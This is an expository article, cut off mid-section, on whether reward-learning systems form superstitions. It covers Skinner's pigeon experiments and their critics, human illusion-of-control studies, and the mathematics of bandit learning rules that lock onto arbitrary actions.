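# Can reinforcement learners be superstitious? Human-like errors in systems that learn from reward

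## What does it mean for a learner from reward to be biased or superstitious?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward. An animal, person or computer program acts, something good or bad follows, and the learner becomes more or less likely to act that way again. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, timed cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes. In 1911 he proposed that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and so tends to recur when the situation does. He called this the law of effect. Computer scientists later built algorithms on the same principle, and engineers now use them to train programs that play games, set prices and hold conversations.

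Thorndike's law requires only that satisfaction follow the response, not that the response produce it. A learner that obeys the law can therefore pick up an action that did nothing to earn its reward, which is usually called superstition. B. F. Skinner's pigeons seemed to do this in 1948, when they developed odd movements while an automatic feeder fed them regardless of what they did.

*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) gives a reason to discuss pigeons, people and programs together: the gradual, error-driven adjustment central to the old conditioning theories is extraordinarily powerful when engineers implement it at scale. Rothschild also concedes that AI systems train on vastly more data than any human meets, that their learning algorithms have no known biological implementation, and that they fail in ways humans do not. So when a program and a person make the same mistake, researchers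 have to check whether the mechanism is the same.

### The loop and the update

In each round of reinforcement learning the learner meets a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which for a program is simply a number. The rule by which the learner chooses is its policy, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Many learners also keep a value estimate for each action, written Q, which is their current prediction of the reward that will follow it. After each reward r the estimate moves part of the way towards what happened:

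Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward predicted. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

A machine has a left and a right button, and each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The learner starts with Q = 0 for the left button and uses α = 0.5. It presses left three times and receives 1, then 0, then 1.

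| Press | Q before | Reward | Prediction error | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The final 0.625 is a weighted average of the three rewards and the starting guess of zero. The latest reward has a weight of 0.5, the one before it 0.25, and the first reward and the starting guess 0.125 each. If the learner instead shrank its step with experience, using 1/n on the nth press, its estimate would be the plain average of its rewards, about 0.67.

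The learner then uses its estimates to choose actions. It exploits what it has learned when it takes the action with the highest estimate, and explores when it tries another. Exploring gives up some immediate reward but may reveal a better action. If the learner only exploits, it collects reward now but leaves any errors in its other estimates uncorrected. The simplest compromise is to take the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random one in a small fraction of rounds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes more refined methods, including one that picks the action with the highest plausible reward, so uncertainty about an action makes the learner more likely to choose it.

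### Which action earned the reward?

With two buttons and an instant payment, the learner can tell which press came just before the money. In most tasks, it is harder to tell which actions led to the reward. A chess player who wins after forty moves must work out which of them contributed to the win. This is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, raised in 1961. A common method adds a prediction of later reward to the update, replacing r with r + γV, where V is the value estimate of the next situation and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Value then passes backwards, over many repetitions, from the reward to the situations and actions that lead up to it.

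Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the credit assignment problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from a finite amount of experience. They illustrate it with a small maze in which the agent chooses between two actions at every step, but only the first choice determines whether it reaches the reward. The later actions on a successful path are closer in time to the reward, so a rule that strengthens whatever came shortly before success will strengthen them most, although they had no effect on the outcome.

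Finite experience is a large part of the problem. Pignatelli and colleagues point out that when feedback is late, noisy and uninformative about causes, a learner can hardly tell a lucky outcome from the result of a good decision. With unlimited varied experience, it could compare winning runs that include a given action with winning runs that don't. With only a few dozen runs, some useless actions will look good by chance.

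### Contingency

Reward can often follow an action even if the action doesn't make it more likely. Psychologists measure how much difference the action makes with an index of contingency called ΔP, which is the probability of the outcome when the action or cue is present minus its probability when the action or cue is absent. ΔP ranges from +1, when the outcome always occurs with the action and never without it, to −1, when it always occurs without the action and never with it. At zero, the outcome is equally likely with or without the action.

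Suppose 60 patients have an illness, and 40 of them take a treatment.

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30 | 10 |
| Untreated | 15 | 5 |

Then ΔP = 30/40 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. The treatment made no difference in these figures, but most treated patients recovered, and two thirds of those who recovered had taken it. A doctor who saw only the treated patients, or only the recovered ones, would have good reason to think the treatment worked.

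People who see the whole table also often judge that the cause works when it doesn't. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) reviews two decades of experiments in which participants made this error. It is called a causal illusion, or an illusion of control when the supposed cause is the participant's own action. In *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* (Barreiro, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Barberia, 2025), 260 people saw the records of 48 fictitious patients with headaches. Half of the patients took a drug, and 18 of 24 recovered in each group. Participants rated the drug's effectiveness at about 53 on average, on a scale from 0 (not at all effective) to 100 (totally effective).

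A serious objection to counting that 53 as a mistake is that ΔP measures what a cause does only if everything else that affects the outcome stays the same with and without it. If doctors gave the drug only to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. Peter Lovibond and colleagues had argued that participants may reasonably suspect something like this, since the instructions in these tasks seldom explain who got the drug and why. Barreiro and colleagues tested this by telling half of their participants that a coin toss decided whether each patient got the drug, and by showing them the toss. The average rating in that half was about 55, so the instruction did not lower it. A second experiment, which also explained why random assignment matters and checked that participants had understood, found no effect either. Suspicion about who got the drug does not seem to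 account for the illusion, at least in this task.

The objection still applies to programs that learn from records of other people's decisions. Rawat notes that wider exploration gives a learner data on more actions but does not remove confounding, where a hidden factor affects both the choice of action and its result.

A value estimate for one action gives only half of ΔP. If a program chooses whether to treat each patient and gets a reward of 1 for each recovery, its estimate for treating will hover around 0.75. That estimate is correct, because three in four treated patients recover. The other half of ΔP is the estimate for not treating, which the program can learn only by leaving some patients untreated. The sign of a causal illusion is therefore in the gap between estimates for different actions, not in a high estimate for one of them. Under noncontingent reward, which arrives whatever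 the learner does, the true gap is zero for every pair of actions.

### Bias, noise and a second meaning of "bias"

A learner can be wrong because its errors lean one way or because they scatter. Call the true value q, the learner's estimate Q, and the average estimate over many repetitions of the same experience m. The error Q − q is then the sum of (Q − m) and (m − q). When one squares this sum and averages over repetitions, the cross term vanishes, because Q − m averages zero by the definition of m. What remains is

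mean squared error = (m − q)² + average of (Q − m)²

that is, squared bias plus variance. Bias is the part that averaging over repetitions leaves in place. Variance measures the noise, and averaging removes it.

Suppose a coin toss decides each payment from the two-button machine, whichever button the learner presses, so the true value of either button is 0.5. Three presses of the left button can produce eight equally likely sequences of rewards. With the update above, these give the estimates 0, 0.125, 0.25 and so on up to 0.875. Their average is 0.4375, so the bias is −0.0625. It comes entirely from the starting guess of zero, which still has an eighth of the weight. The squared bias is about 0.004 and the variance is about 0.082, so more than 95% of the average squared error is noise.

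Whether an error is bias or noise depends on what we average over. A learner whose first presses went well may end at 0.875 for the left button and press it all day, while another with different luck settles on the right. Nothing about the machine justifies either habit. Across a thousand such learners the preferences cancel, so the error in the choice of button is noise, even though each learner's habit is firm. But if nearly all of the same learners overestimate how much better their favourite button is than the other, their error in that quantity is a bias.

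"Bias" in machine learning can also mean inductive bias, the assumptions a learner makes about how new cases resemble past ones. Every learner needs such assumptions to generalise, though they can cause errors where they don't hold. The update with a fixed α, for example, gives most weight to recent rewards, which makes sense if the world gradually changes. A neural network that has learned to act on one image will act similarly on images it represents as similar. Bayesian models of learning make their assumptions explicit because, as Rothschild observes, they need a complete set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. Neural networks need no explicit list, and their assumptions lie in their architecture and training. From here on, "bias" alone means error in a consistent direction.

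### Two senses of superstition

The word "superstition" also has two meanings. The first is a behaviour kept up by accidental reward. Reward happens to follow an action, so the learner repeats the action more often, which makes the next chance reward more likely to follow it too. Psychologists call this adventitious reinforcement. *Superstition in the Network* (2019), a study of agents playing deceptive video games, borrows the word from Skinner's work to describe agents whose behaviour resembled that of his pigeons. The second meaning is a false belief about causes. Matute and colleagues use the word in this second sense, for beliefs that current evidence does not support, many of which involve causal illusions.

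A learner can have a superstitious habit without a superstitious belief. In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built a noughts-and-crosses player out of matchboxes, one for each position, with beads of a different colour for each possible move. He drew a bead at random to pick each move, and after the game he added beads to the boxes he had used or took some away, depending on the result. A single box of this kind could play the coin-toss machine, starting with one red bead for left and one blue bead for right, and gaining a bead of the drawn colour after every payment. If red comes out first and the machine pays, the chance of pressing left again rises from one half to two thirds. This is the start of a superstitious habit, but the box contains only beads, with no record of what the right button would have paid and no statement about causes that could be false.

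Programs with more internal structure come closer to having beliefs. Rawat distinguishes model-free algorithms, which learn values or a policy directly from experience, from model-based ones, which plan with an explicit representation of what each action leads to. If that representation says "left is rewarded nine times in ten" when the true rate is five in ten, the program holds something very like a false causal belief, and its plans will depend on it. A model-free learner with estimates of 0.625 for left and 0 for right is harder to classify. The gap between its estimates is false and steers its behaviour, but whether that counts as a belief depends on how broadly one defines the word, so "false estimate" is the safer term.

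The belief can also exist without the habit. The people who rated the headache drug only watched and predicted. They never decided who took it, so a recovery could not strengthen any action of theirs. Matute and colleagues describe a more familiar case, in which a supporter goes to the kitchen just as his team loses and feels somewhat responsible, even though he knows his absence changed nothing. Because habit and belief can occur separately, an experiment that records only what a learner does can establish a superstitious habit, but it would need a further test to establish a false belief behind it.

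Three questions about learners from reward remain open: whether such errors occur and in which learners, how an experimenter can detect one when luck alone will give most learners lopsided estimates, and what makes the result an error. The last question has rival answers because someone who always presses left on the coin-toss machine, convinced that left is lucky, believes something false but loses no money by it.

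## What have experiments on superstition in animals and people shown?

### Skinner's eight pigeons

The best-known evidence for superstition in a system that learns from reward comes from an experiment on eight pigeons, described in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). Skinner kept each bird hungry, at 75% of its well-fed weight, and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock moved a food hopper within reach for five seconds at a time, usually every 15 seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

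Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these movements to a noticeable degree before the regular feedings began.

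Skinner explained the habits by accidental reward. When food happens to follow an action, the animal repeats that action more often, so the next feeding is more likely to follow it too. The interval between feedings matters because every repetition without food weakens the habit. Feeding every fifteen seconds was effective at producing habits, and feeding every minute was much less so. However, one habit, once formed, persisted when Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes.

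One bird developed a habit of hopping from its right foot to its left. When Skinner stopped the food altogether, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he resumed the timed feeding. After he extinguished it a second time and resumed the feeding again, the bird picked up a different habit, walking about the cage. If chance selects the movement, it should vary between birds and in the same bird on different occasions. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck. He claimed only that a pigeon behaves "as if" its movement caused the food, which leaves open whether the pigeon believes it did.

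Skinner's evidence was thin by later standards. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) points out that Skinner's paper contains a single quantitative record, of the hopping bird, and otherwise relies on description. Skinner also noted that pigeons behave much alike just after a feeding, when they stand near the hopper and face its wall, and become more varied as the seconds pass. With a very short interval between feedings, he expected every bird simply to hold its head towards the opening. So even on his account, accidental reinforcement could strengthen only what pigeons already tend to do around food.

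### What the birds did between feedings

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but tracked timing much more closely. Four pigeons received grain for two seconds regardless of their behaviour, every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. An observer pressed a separate button for each kind of behaviour to record when in the interval it occurred.

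The behaviour settled into two parts. Early in the interval, the birds turned, flapped their wings or pecked at the floor. Staddon and Simmelhag called these "interim activities". They varied from bird to bird and seldom coincided with food. Later in the interval, each bird began its "terminal response", which continued until the food came. In all four birds, this eventually became pecking at the wall that held the feeder, and its timing followed the likelihood of food quite closely. The irregular schedule happened never to deliver food between 13 and 21 seconds after the previous delivery. Two of the birds pecked less during that stretch, and one of them briefly went back to turning.

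The strongest evidence against Skinner's account is how the pecking arose. In their first sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. They later stopped abruptly and pecked at the wall instead, although under Skinner's account accidental reward should have strengthened the first behavior most. One bird made this switch between the seventh and eighth sessions on the 12-second schedule, and it had not pecked in any earlier session.

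Staddon and Simmelhag took part of their explanation from Pavlov. An animal that learns that a signal precedes food often comes to treat the signal as it treats food, which psychologists call stimulus substitution. On this account, the signal was the passage of time, and the pigeons pecked because they peck at food. Other experiments had already shown such behaviour where reward could not have produced it, because the behaviour delayed or prevented the reward. In 1969, David and Harriet Williams found that pigeons go on pecking at a light that precedes food even when each peck switches off the light and cancels the feeding. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, recalls a raccoon that had learned to deposit a coin for food but spent its time "washing" the coin instead. But Staddon and Simmelhag did not think substitution explained everything, such as why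 the birds pecked at the wall and not at the feeder.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, then tested the two explanations against each other in nine experiments, most of them with four birds fed every 15 seconds. They used a large chamber, about 80 centimetres each way, to make a bird's position relative to the feeder easy to see. In the first experiment, all four birds did nearly the same thing. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to its wall and stepped from side to side, bobbed their heads and bumped the wall with their breasts. None pecked the wall. This "wall-directed" behaviour appeared within the first two days, which left little time for accidental reinforcement to have produced it.

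Several of the later experiments tried to make accidental reward do its work:

| What Timberlake and Lucas changed | What accidental reward predicts | What the birds did |
|---|---|---|
| Trained two birds to peck and two to turn, then switched to free food | The trained act persists, because food keeps catching it | Pecking and turning fell away and wall-directed behaviour replaced them |
| Stopped food for 12 sessions, then resumed it | A new habit, as in Skinner's hopping bird | The old wall-directed behaviour came back |
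| Gave food as soon as the bird had stayed by the hopper for 3 seconds | A clear rise in wall-directed behaviour | No consistent rise |
| Withheld food if the bird was by the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour never takes hold | All four birds developed it at first, and one kept it up |

The fourth result is the hardest to reconcile with Skinner's account, because the birds took up a behaviour that lost them food. When three of them gave it up, they stood off to one side or circled instead, as Timberlake and Lucas had already seen birds do on free food. In the last experiment, Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two birds circled it with their heads bobbing towards the ground, much as pigeons do when they search a field for grain, although another still spent most of its time at a side wall. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding triggers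 parts of the pigeon's existing food-searching behaviour, and that which parts appear depends on the surroundings.

Work on other birds supports them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons under free feeding, while chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, as their wild counterparts do when foraging. Accidental reward does not explain why these habits differ by species.

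### What survives of accidental reward

Skinner never accepted the criticism. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's extract from *Upon Further Reflection*, he writes that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration, and that the form of the ritual was unpredictable. In *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, Ono (1990) also doubts that the later studies replicate Skinner's, because they focus on the behaviour birds settle into after long exposure. Timberlake and Lucas agree that Skinner probably watched his birds early in training, when the birds may have differed more from one another, but the two researchers had no firm evidence that such differences last.

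Timberlake and Lucas's own data are consistent with reward playing some role. Birds that had learned to turn moved about more under free food than birds that had learned to peck. Withholding food reduced wall-directed behaviour in three of four birds. Individual birds also had recognisable styles, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more. Accidental reward could explain these differences, but Timberlake and Lucas did not think it created the behaviour. They reasoned that if birds started out behaving alike and reward then shaped their behaviour, the birds should grow more different over time, but their impression was that the birds grew more alike.

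Accidental reward is more likely to maintain an action that the animal has already learned because it earned reward. In *Superstitious key pecking after three peck-produced reinforcements* (Neuringer, 1970), only the first three pecks of inexperienced pigeons at a key earned grain. For about 50 sessions after that, grain came whatever the birds did, and they pecked throughout. But the review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez includes many studies in which key-pecking declined after the switch to free food, often almost to nothing. They add that several of the studies that did find persistence, including Neuringer's, used lights that regularly came before food, and such lights can elicit pecking even when it isn't rewarded.

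To reduce a client's harmful behaviour, therapists often deliver rewards on a timetable, regardless of what the client does. This practice is a large, informal test of accidental reward. If such reward were powerful, it would frequently keep the harmful behaviour going or create odd new habits. Ingvarsson and Fernandez find that previously rewarded behaviour seldom persists under these schedules, and only briefly when it does. Skinner's account has therefore held up poorly as an explanation of how his pigeons' rituals began, though coincidence may still shape or prolong a habit.

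### Levers, buttons and useless presses

The same doubts apply to people, who also bring existing behaviour to an experiment. In *Superstitious behavior in humans*, Ono (1987) put 20 undergraduates one at a time in front of three large levers and a counter. A point arrived every 30 or 60 seconds on average, at fixed or varying intervals, with a red lamp and a short buzz. Ono did not ask the students to do anything in particular, and nothing they did affected the points. Only three of the 20 developed persistent superstitious behaviour.

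Useless actions are more common when some other action earns a reward. Catania and Cutts (1963), in *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, gave people two buttons. Presses on one earned a reward at irregular times, every 30 seconds on average, and presses on the other never earned anything. Most participants pressed both. An obvious explanation is that people would press the useless button, switch to the good one and earn a reward, which strengthened the whole sequence. When Catania and Cutts added a short delay, so that a press on the good button could not earn a reward right after a switch, participants stopped pressing the useless button.

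This is some of the best evidence that accidental reward affects people's behavior, because the habit disappeared when the researchers removed the coincidence. It isn't conclusive, because the delay also meant that every visit to the useless button postponed the next reward, which would discourage such visits whatever had started them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also object that nobody showed that reward had produced the extra presses.

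Language makes experiments on people harder to interpret. A person told to earn points will look for a rule, and may follow one suggested by a coincidence. The useless behaviour then comes from a false belief that the person has put into words, and reward may never have strengthened the action directly. Ingvarsson and Fernandez consider this explanation at least as plausible as accidental reward in many human studies. Most later research on people therefore measures belief, by asking participants how much control they have or how well a supposed cause works.

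### Frequent outcomes and frequent causes

In 1979 the American psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson asked students to judge how much control they had over a light. On each trial the student either pressed a button or left it alone, and the light then came on or stayed off. In some problems the light came on equally often whether or not the student pressed the button, so ΔP was zero. Nondepressed students still claimed control when the light came on often, but claimed much less when it came on rarely.

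Buetti and Lleras (2012), in *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience*, illustrate the pattern with a person who presses either of two keys to make a happy face appear. If the face appears 75% of the time with either key, people report some control, though not complete control. If it appears 25% of the time, they report little or none. They have no actual control in either case. Psychologists call this tendency to feel more control when the outcome is more frequent the outcome-frequency or outcome-density effect.

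Superstition can also appear with unpleasant outcomes. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe a study by Stanley Aeschleman and colleagues in which people tried to keep the word "bad" off a screen. The word appeared every six seconds for some and every six minutes for others, whatever they did. Those who rarely saw it reported more control. The researchers concluded that avoiding something unpleasant is especially likely to breed superstition. But the people who rarely saw the word were also succeeding nearly all the time, so this looks like the same effect of frequent success.

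Alloy and Abramson's work became famous for a different result. Their depressed students were hardly misled by how often the light came on, which led to the idea that depressed people are "sadder but wiser". This idea has held up less well. Bownds (2022), in *Sadder but Wiser?*, reports a replication by Dev and colleagues that found no such link with depressive symptoms. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objects that the team repeated only one of the original four experiments, the one with the least robust findings. In a dissertation, Cobbs found that clinically depressed people judged no more accurately than others. All of Cobbs's participants seemed to base their estimates on how often they were rewarded, so outcome frequency seems to affect people's judgments whether or not depression makes them more accurate.

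The second regularity is that people rate a useless cause as more effective when it is present more often. Matute and colleagues review experiments that show this, most of which use medical records like those of the headache drug. The examples that follow each have 100 patients and differ only in how many take the drug or how many recover.

| | 80 take it, 75% recover | 20 take it, 75% recover | 80 take it, 25% recover |
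|---|---|---|---|
| Took it, recovered | 60 | 15 | 20 |
| Took it, did not recover | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Did not take it, recovered | 15 | 60 | 5 |
| Did not take it, did not recover | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Records that fit "the drug works" | 65 | 35 | 35 |

ΔP is zero in every column. Treated patients who recovered and untreated patients who did not both fit the idea that the drug works. When the drug and recovery are both common, these patients make up 65 of the 100 records. Someone who tallies the cases for and against will wrongly conclude that the drug helps, even without wishful thinking.

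Tallying cannot fully explain the ratings, however. Of the 48 records that Barreiro and colleagues used, 24 fitted the idea and 24 went against it, yet the average rating was about 53. Participants probably gave extra weight to the 18 patients who took the drug and got better. Part of that 53 may also come from the scale, which started at zero, the correct answer, so anyone who misread the task or answered at random could only push the average up. Differences between conditions are safer evidence because all the participants use the same scale, so the two frequency effects are more informative than the size of any single rating.

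The effect of cause frequency matters most when the cause is the person's own action. Someone who badly wants an outcome acts often, which produces many coincidences between acting and succeeding and leaves few chances to see what happens without acting. *Behavior and illusions* (Benvenuti, de Toledo and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment consistent with this. Forty students could respond while receiving points that did not depend on what they did. Students who could exchange their points for photocopy vouchers responded more and claimed more control, and the two measures were positively correlated across students. Responding more may have strengthened the sense of control, but people who believe they are in control also have a reason to respond more, so the correlation does not show which came first.

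### How a useless habit passes from person to person

Many people lose their superstitions on their own when rewards keep arriving whatever they do. In the 2018 experiment, Benvenuti and colleagues showed ten people a coloured rectangle they could click. Points arrived at irregular times, regardless of clicking, when the rectangle was one colour, and never arrived when it was another. Over three sessions, the median rate of clicking fell by about a third, and people's average estimate of their control fell from 4.6 to 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

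Another 28 people took part in four chains. Each watched someone work on the task, then took over while the next person watched. The first worker in every chain was a confederate of the researchers, who clicked only during the colour in which points arrived, as if the clicks were earning them. In two chains the colours kept their meaning, and everyone copied this ritual except the last person in one chain, who clicked in both colours. People in these two chains also claimed more control than people who had worked alone. In the other two chains the researchers swapped the colours' meanings at every change of worker. Everyone clicked in both colours, even though points came in only one, and their estimates of control did not differ reliably from those of people working alone.

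So a useless habit can outlast the person who started it. The reason is less clear. Each person in a chain worked for only one session of three to six minutes, while the people working alone lost confidence mainly from the second session on. The habit may have survived in the chains partly because people were replaced before they had time to find out that clicking did nothing. People in a chain also copied one another, so the twelve who saw constant colours are closer to two independent observations than to twelve.

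### Can an illusion of control be a reasonable inference?

Yon, Bunce and Press (2020), in *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur*, propose that these results arise because people are good at noticing links between actions and outcomes, not because they hold inflated beliefs about their own powers, as many psychologists have thought. Even real control is imperfect in everyday life, since a friend or an old car doesn't always respond in the same way. Someone who is good at noticing such links will also notice links that arise by chance, and has no way of telling them from weak but real control.

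They tested this with 48 adults, who moved a hand in circles without seeing it while they watched a dot on a screen. The dot followed the hand on half of the 300 trials and replayed a movement from an earlier trial on the other half. Participants knew that both kinds of trial were equally common, and after each one they reported whether they had controlled the dot. They claimed control on 88% of the trials where they had it and 36% of the trials where they didn't. Their errors leaned towards claiming control, since they missed it on only 12% of the trials where they had it.

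Participants falsely claimed control mostly when the replayed movement happened to match their hand closely. Yon and colleagues compared two models of the decision. In the first, people responded only to the match between hand and dot. The second added a general readiness to claim control whatever the evidence. The first model accounted for about 66.5% of the differences between participants in the strength of the illusion, and the second accounted for 66.9%, an improvement that chance could easily produce.

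In this task, then, inflated self-belief explains almost nothing beyond what the evidence on the screen explains. But this account is incomplete. When Yon and colleagues used a simpler model to simulate participants who responded only to the match, the simulated bias towards claiming control was less than a third as large as the real one (−0.22 against −0.71 on their index, where zero means no bias).

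The argument is also hard to extend to the medical records. A replayed hand movement can resemble the participant's own by accident, so a participant who claims control is responding to a real correlation. In the records that Barreiro and colleagues used, the two recovery rates were exactly equal. A participant might have seen a misleading run among the first few patients, but there was no chance correlation over the full set.

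## How can reward that no action causes still fix a habit?

Accidental reward turned out to be a poor explanation of how Skinner's pigeons acquired their rituals. It may still fix habits in a program, where the programmer chooses the learning rule and can often work out exactly what the rule will do. Reward that no action causes always produces a permanent habit under some common rules, but only a mild preference or none under others.

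### Linear reward-inaction

One of the oldest learning rules, which engineers call the linear reward-inaction rule, has a policy but no value estimates. When reward follows an action, the rule raises that action's probability from p to p + α(1 − p) and multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − α, so the total stays at 1. When no reward follows, the probabilities stay the same. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, trace the rule to Norman in mathematical psychology and, independently, to Shapiro and Narendra in engineering.

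Suppose a learner has four actions, each with a probability of 0.25, and uses α = 0.1. Reward arrives at every step, whatever the learner does. The probability of the first action it happens to choose rises to 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.325, and the other three fall to 0.225 each. If the learner chooses the same action again, that probability rises to 0.3925. Skinner proposed this loop for his pigeons.

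On average, though, the rule favours no action. The learner chooses a given action with probability p, which adds α(1 − p), and chooses something else with probability 1 − p, which takes away αp. The expected change is therefore

p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

In the example, a one-in-four chance of gaining 0.075 exactly balances a three-in-four chance of losing 0.025.

An expected change of zero doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. To see where it goes, take the product p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the learner chooses the action, the product becomes (p + α(1 − p)) × (1 − α)(1 − p). If it chooses another, the product becomes (1 − α)p × (1 − p + αp). Weighting these by p and 1 − p and adding them gives

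expected new product = (1 − α)(1 + α) × p(1 − p) = (1 − α²) × p(1 − p)

With α = 0.1, the product shrinks by 1% per step on average, from 0.1875 at the start to about 0.07 after 100 steps and about 0.001 after 500.

By a standard theorem of probability, a bounded quantity with zero expected change settles at some value. Since the average product shrinks to zero, p can only settle at 0 or 1. The average of p over many learners stays at 0.25, so exactly a quarter of them must finish at 1. The same holds for each of the four actions, so every learner ends up choosing a single action for ever, and a quarter of the learners settle on each action. Lamberton and colleagues prove this for two actions, and their proof covers four if one treats the other three as a single alternative.

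The argument works from any point in a run, so an action's current probability is also its chance of becoming the permanent habit. The first reward raises the rewarded action's chance from 25% to 32.5%, so that action will still probably not become the habit. The probabilities usually rise and fall for a while before a habit forms.

If reward arrives with probability q, the factor becomes 1 − qα². Rarer reward or a smaller step size α delays the lock-in but doesn't prevent it. The average product halves in about 69 steps when α = 0.1 and reward is certain, in about 138 steps when α = 0.1 and q = 0.5, and in about 6,900 steps when α = 0.01 and reward is certain.

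The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that when one action is better, the rule can still settle on the wrong one, but a small enough α makes this as unlikely as one likes. For two actions that earn reward 80% and 40% of the time, with even starting probabilities and α = 0.01, a bound derived by Lamberton and colleagues gives at most about a 4% chance of ending on the worse one. But when the actions are equally good, the chance of a permanent preference is 100% for every fixed α.

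Steps that shrink quickly enough leave the learner with a partial preference. For example, Michie's matchbox starts with one bead of each colour, and each bead it gains from the coin-toss machine matters less than the one before. This process is called Pólya's urn. The share of red beads settles down, but every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One box in five ends up drawing the same colour more than 90% of the time, though every box continues to draw both colours.

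### Counting failures against the action

Reward-inaction leaves the probabilities unchanged after an unrewarded choice. Skinner, however, held that each repetition without food weakens the pigeon's habit. In *A penalized bandit algorithm*, Lamberton and Pagès study a rule that includes this weakening. Success has the same effect as before, but failure lowers the chosen action's probability p by αρp, where ρ sets how heavily failure counts relative to success.

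With two actions and the same reward probability q for both, the successes cancel on average, as they did above. The failures don't. The learner chooses the action and fails with probability p(1 − q), which costs it αρp. It chooses the other action and fails with probability (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives the first action αρ(1 − p). The expected change is

αρ(1 − q) × [(1 − p)² − p²] = αρ(1 − q)(1 − 2p)

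This is negative when p is above one half and positive when it is below, because the favoured action is chosen on more of the failed trials and loses more probability each time. If a coin toss decides the reward, with α = 0.1 and ρ = 1, a probability of 0.9 falls on average to 0.86 at the next step. The policy keeps fluctuating around one half if α stays fixed, but Lamberton and Pagès prove that it settles there if α shrinks at a suitable rate.

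The pull towards one half contains the factor 1 − q, so it weakens as reward becomes more frequent and disappears when reward always comes. The four-action learner above is always rewarded, so it would lock in under this rule too. Skinner believed that short feeding intervals were best for producing superstition, which fits the same logic, whatever the pigeons were really doing. *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015) describes a variant that could help because it slightly penalises the chosen action after some successes as well as after failures, which lets the learner escape from traps more easily.

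Penalties can stop the learner from settling on the better action. With rewards at 80% and 40% and ρ = 1, the expected change is zero at p = 0.75, so the learner keeps choosing the worse action about a quarter of the time. Lamberton and Pagès solve this by letting ρ shrink slowly towards zero. The learner then ends up always choosing the better action, and it still returns to one half when the two are equal, as long as α shrinks fast enough relative to ρ.

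### Learners that estimate values

A learner that estimates the value of each action has a different safeguard. Its updates move each estimate towards the average reward for that action. When reward doesn't depend on the action, those averages are all the same, so a learner that keeps trying every action ends up with equal estimates, apart from noise.

A purely greedy learner does not keep trying every action. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, it breaks ties at random and rewards are 0 or 1. The estimate for the first rewarded action rises to 0.1 (with α = 0.1) and the others stay at zero, so the learner repeats that action forever. Each unrewarded try lowers that estimate by a tenth of its value, so it never reaches zero. The habit would therefore survive even if rewards stopped, whereas Skinner's hopping bird had nearly stopped after 10,000 hops. Greedy choice can also make a learner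 abandon a good action after a few unlucky results, but here the learner may never have tried the actions it neglects.

Higher starting estimates remove this habit. If every estimate starts at 2 and reward is always 1, the estimate for the first action chosen falls to 1.9. The learner then switches to an untried action, then another, and all the estimates fall towards 1 together.

Random exploration also equalises the estimates, but it may leave the behaviour lopsided. Suppose a learner starts with estimates of zero, chooses the action with the highest estimate 90% of the time, and otherwise picks any of the four actions at random. If every try earns a reward of 1, an action's estimate after n tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. In exact arithmetic, the most-tried action always has a slightly higher estimate than the others, so the learner keeps choosing it 92.5% of the time. This superstitious habit persists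 even when all four estimates are almost equal and almost correct. If the choice probabilities instead depended smoothly on the estimates, the learner would return to choosing all four actions about equally.

### Policy gradients and baselines

Many modern programs learn by policy gradient, which means that they adjust the policy directly in the direction that seems to raise average reward. A simple version has a number θ for each action, called its preference, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to e^θ. After the learner chooses action a and receives reward r, the preferences change as follows:

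- the chosen action's preference rises by α(r − b)(1 − p), where p is its probability
- every other action's preference falls by α(r − b) times that action's own probability.

The baseline b is a reference point for the reward, usually a running average of past rewards.

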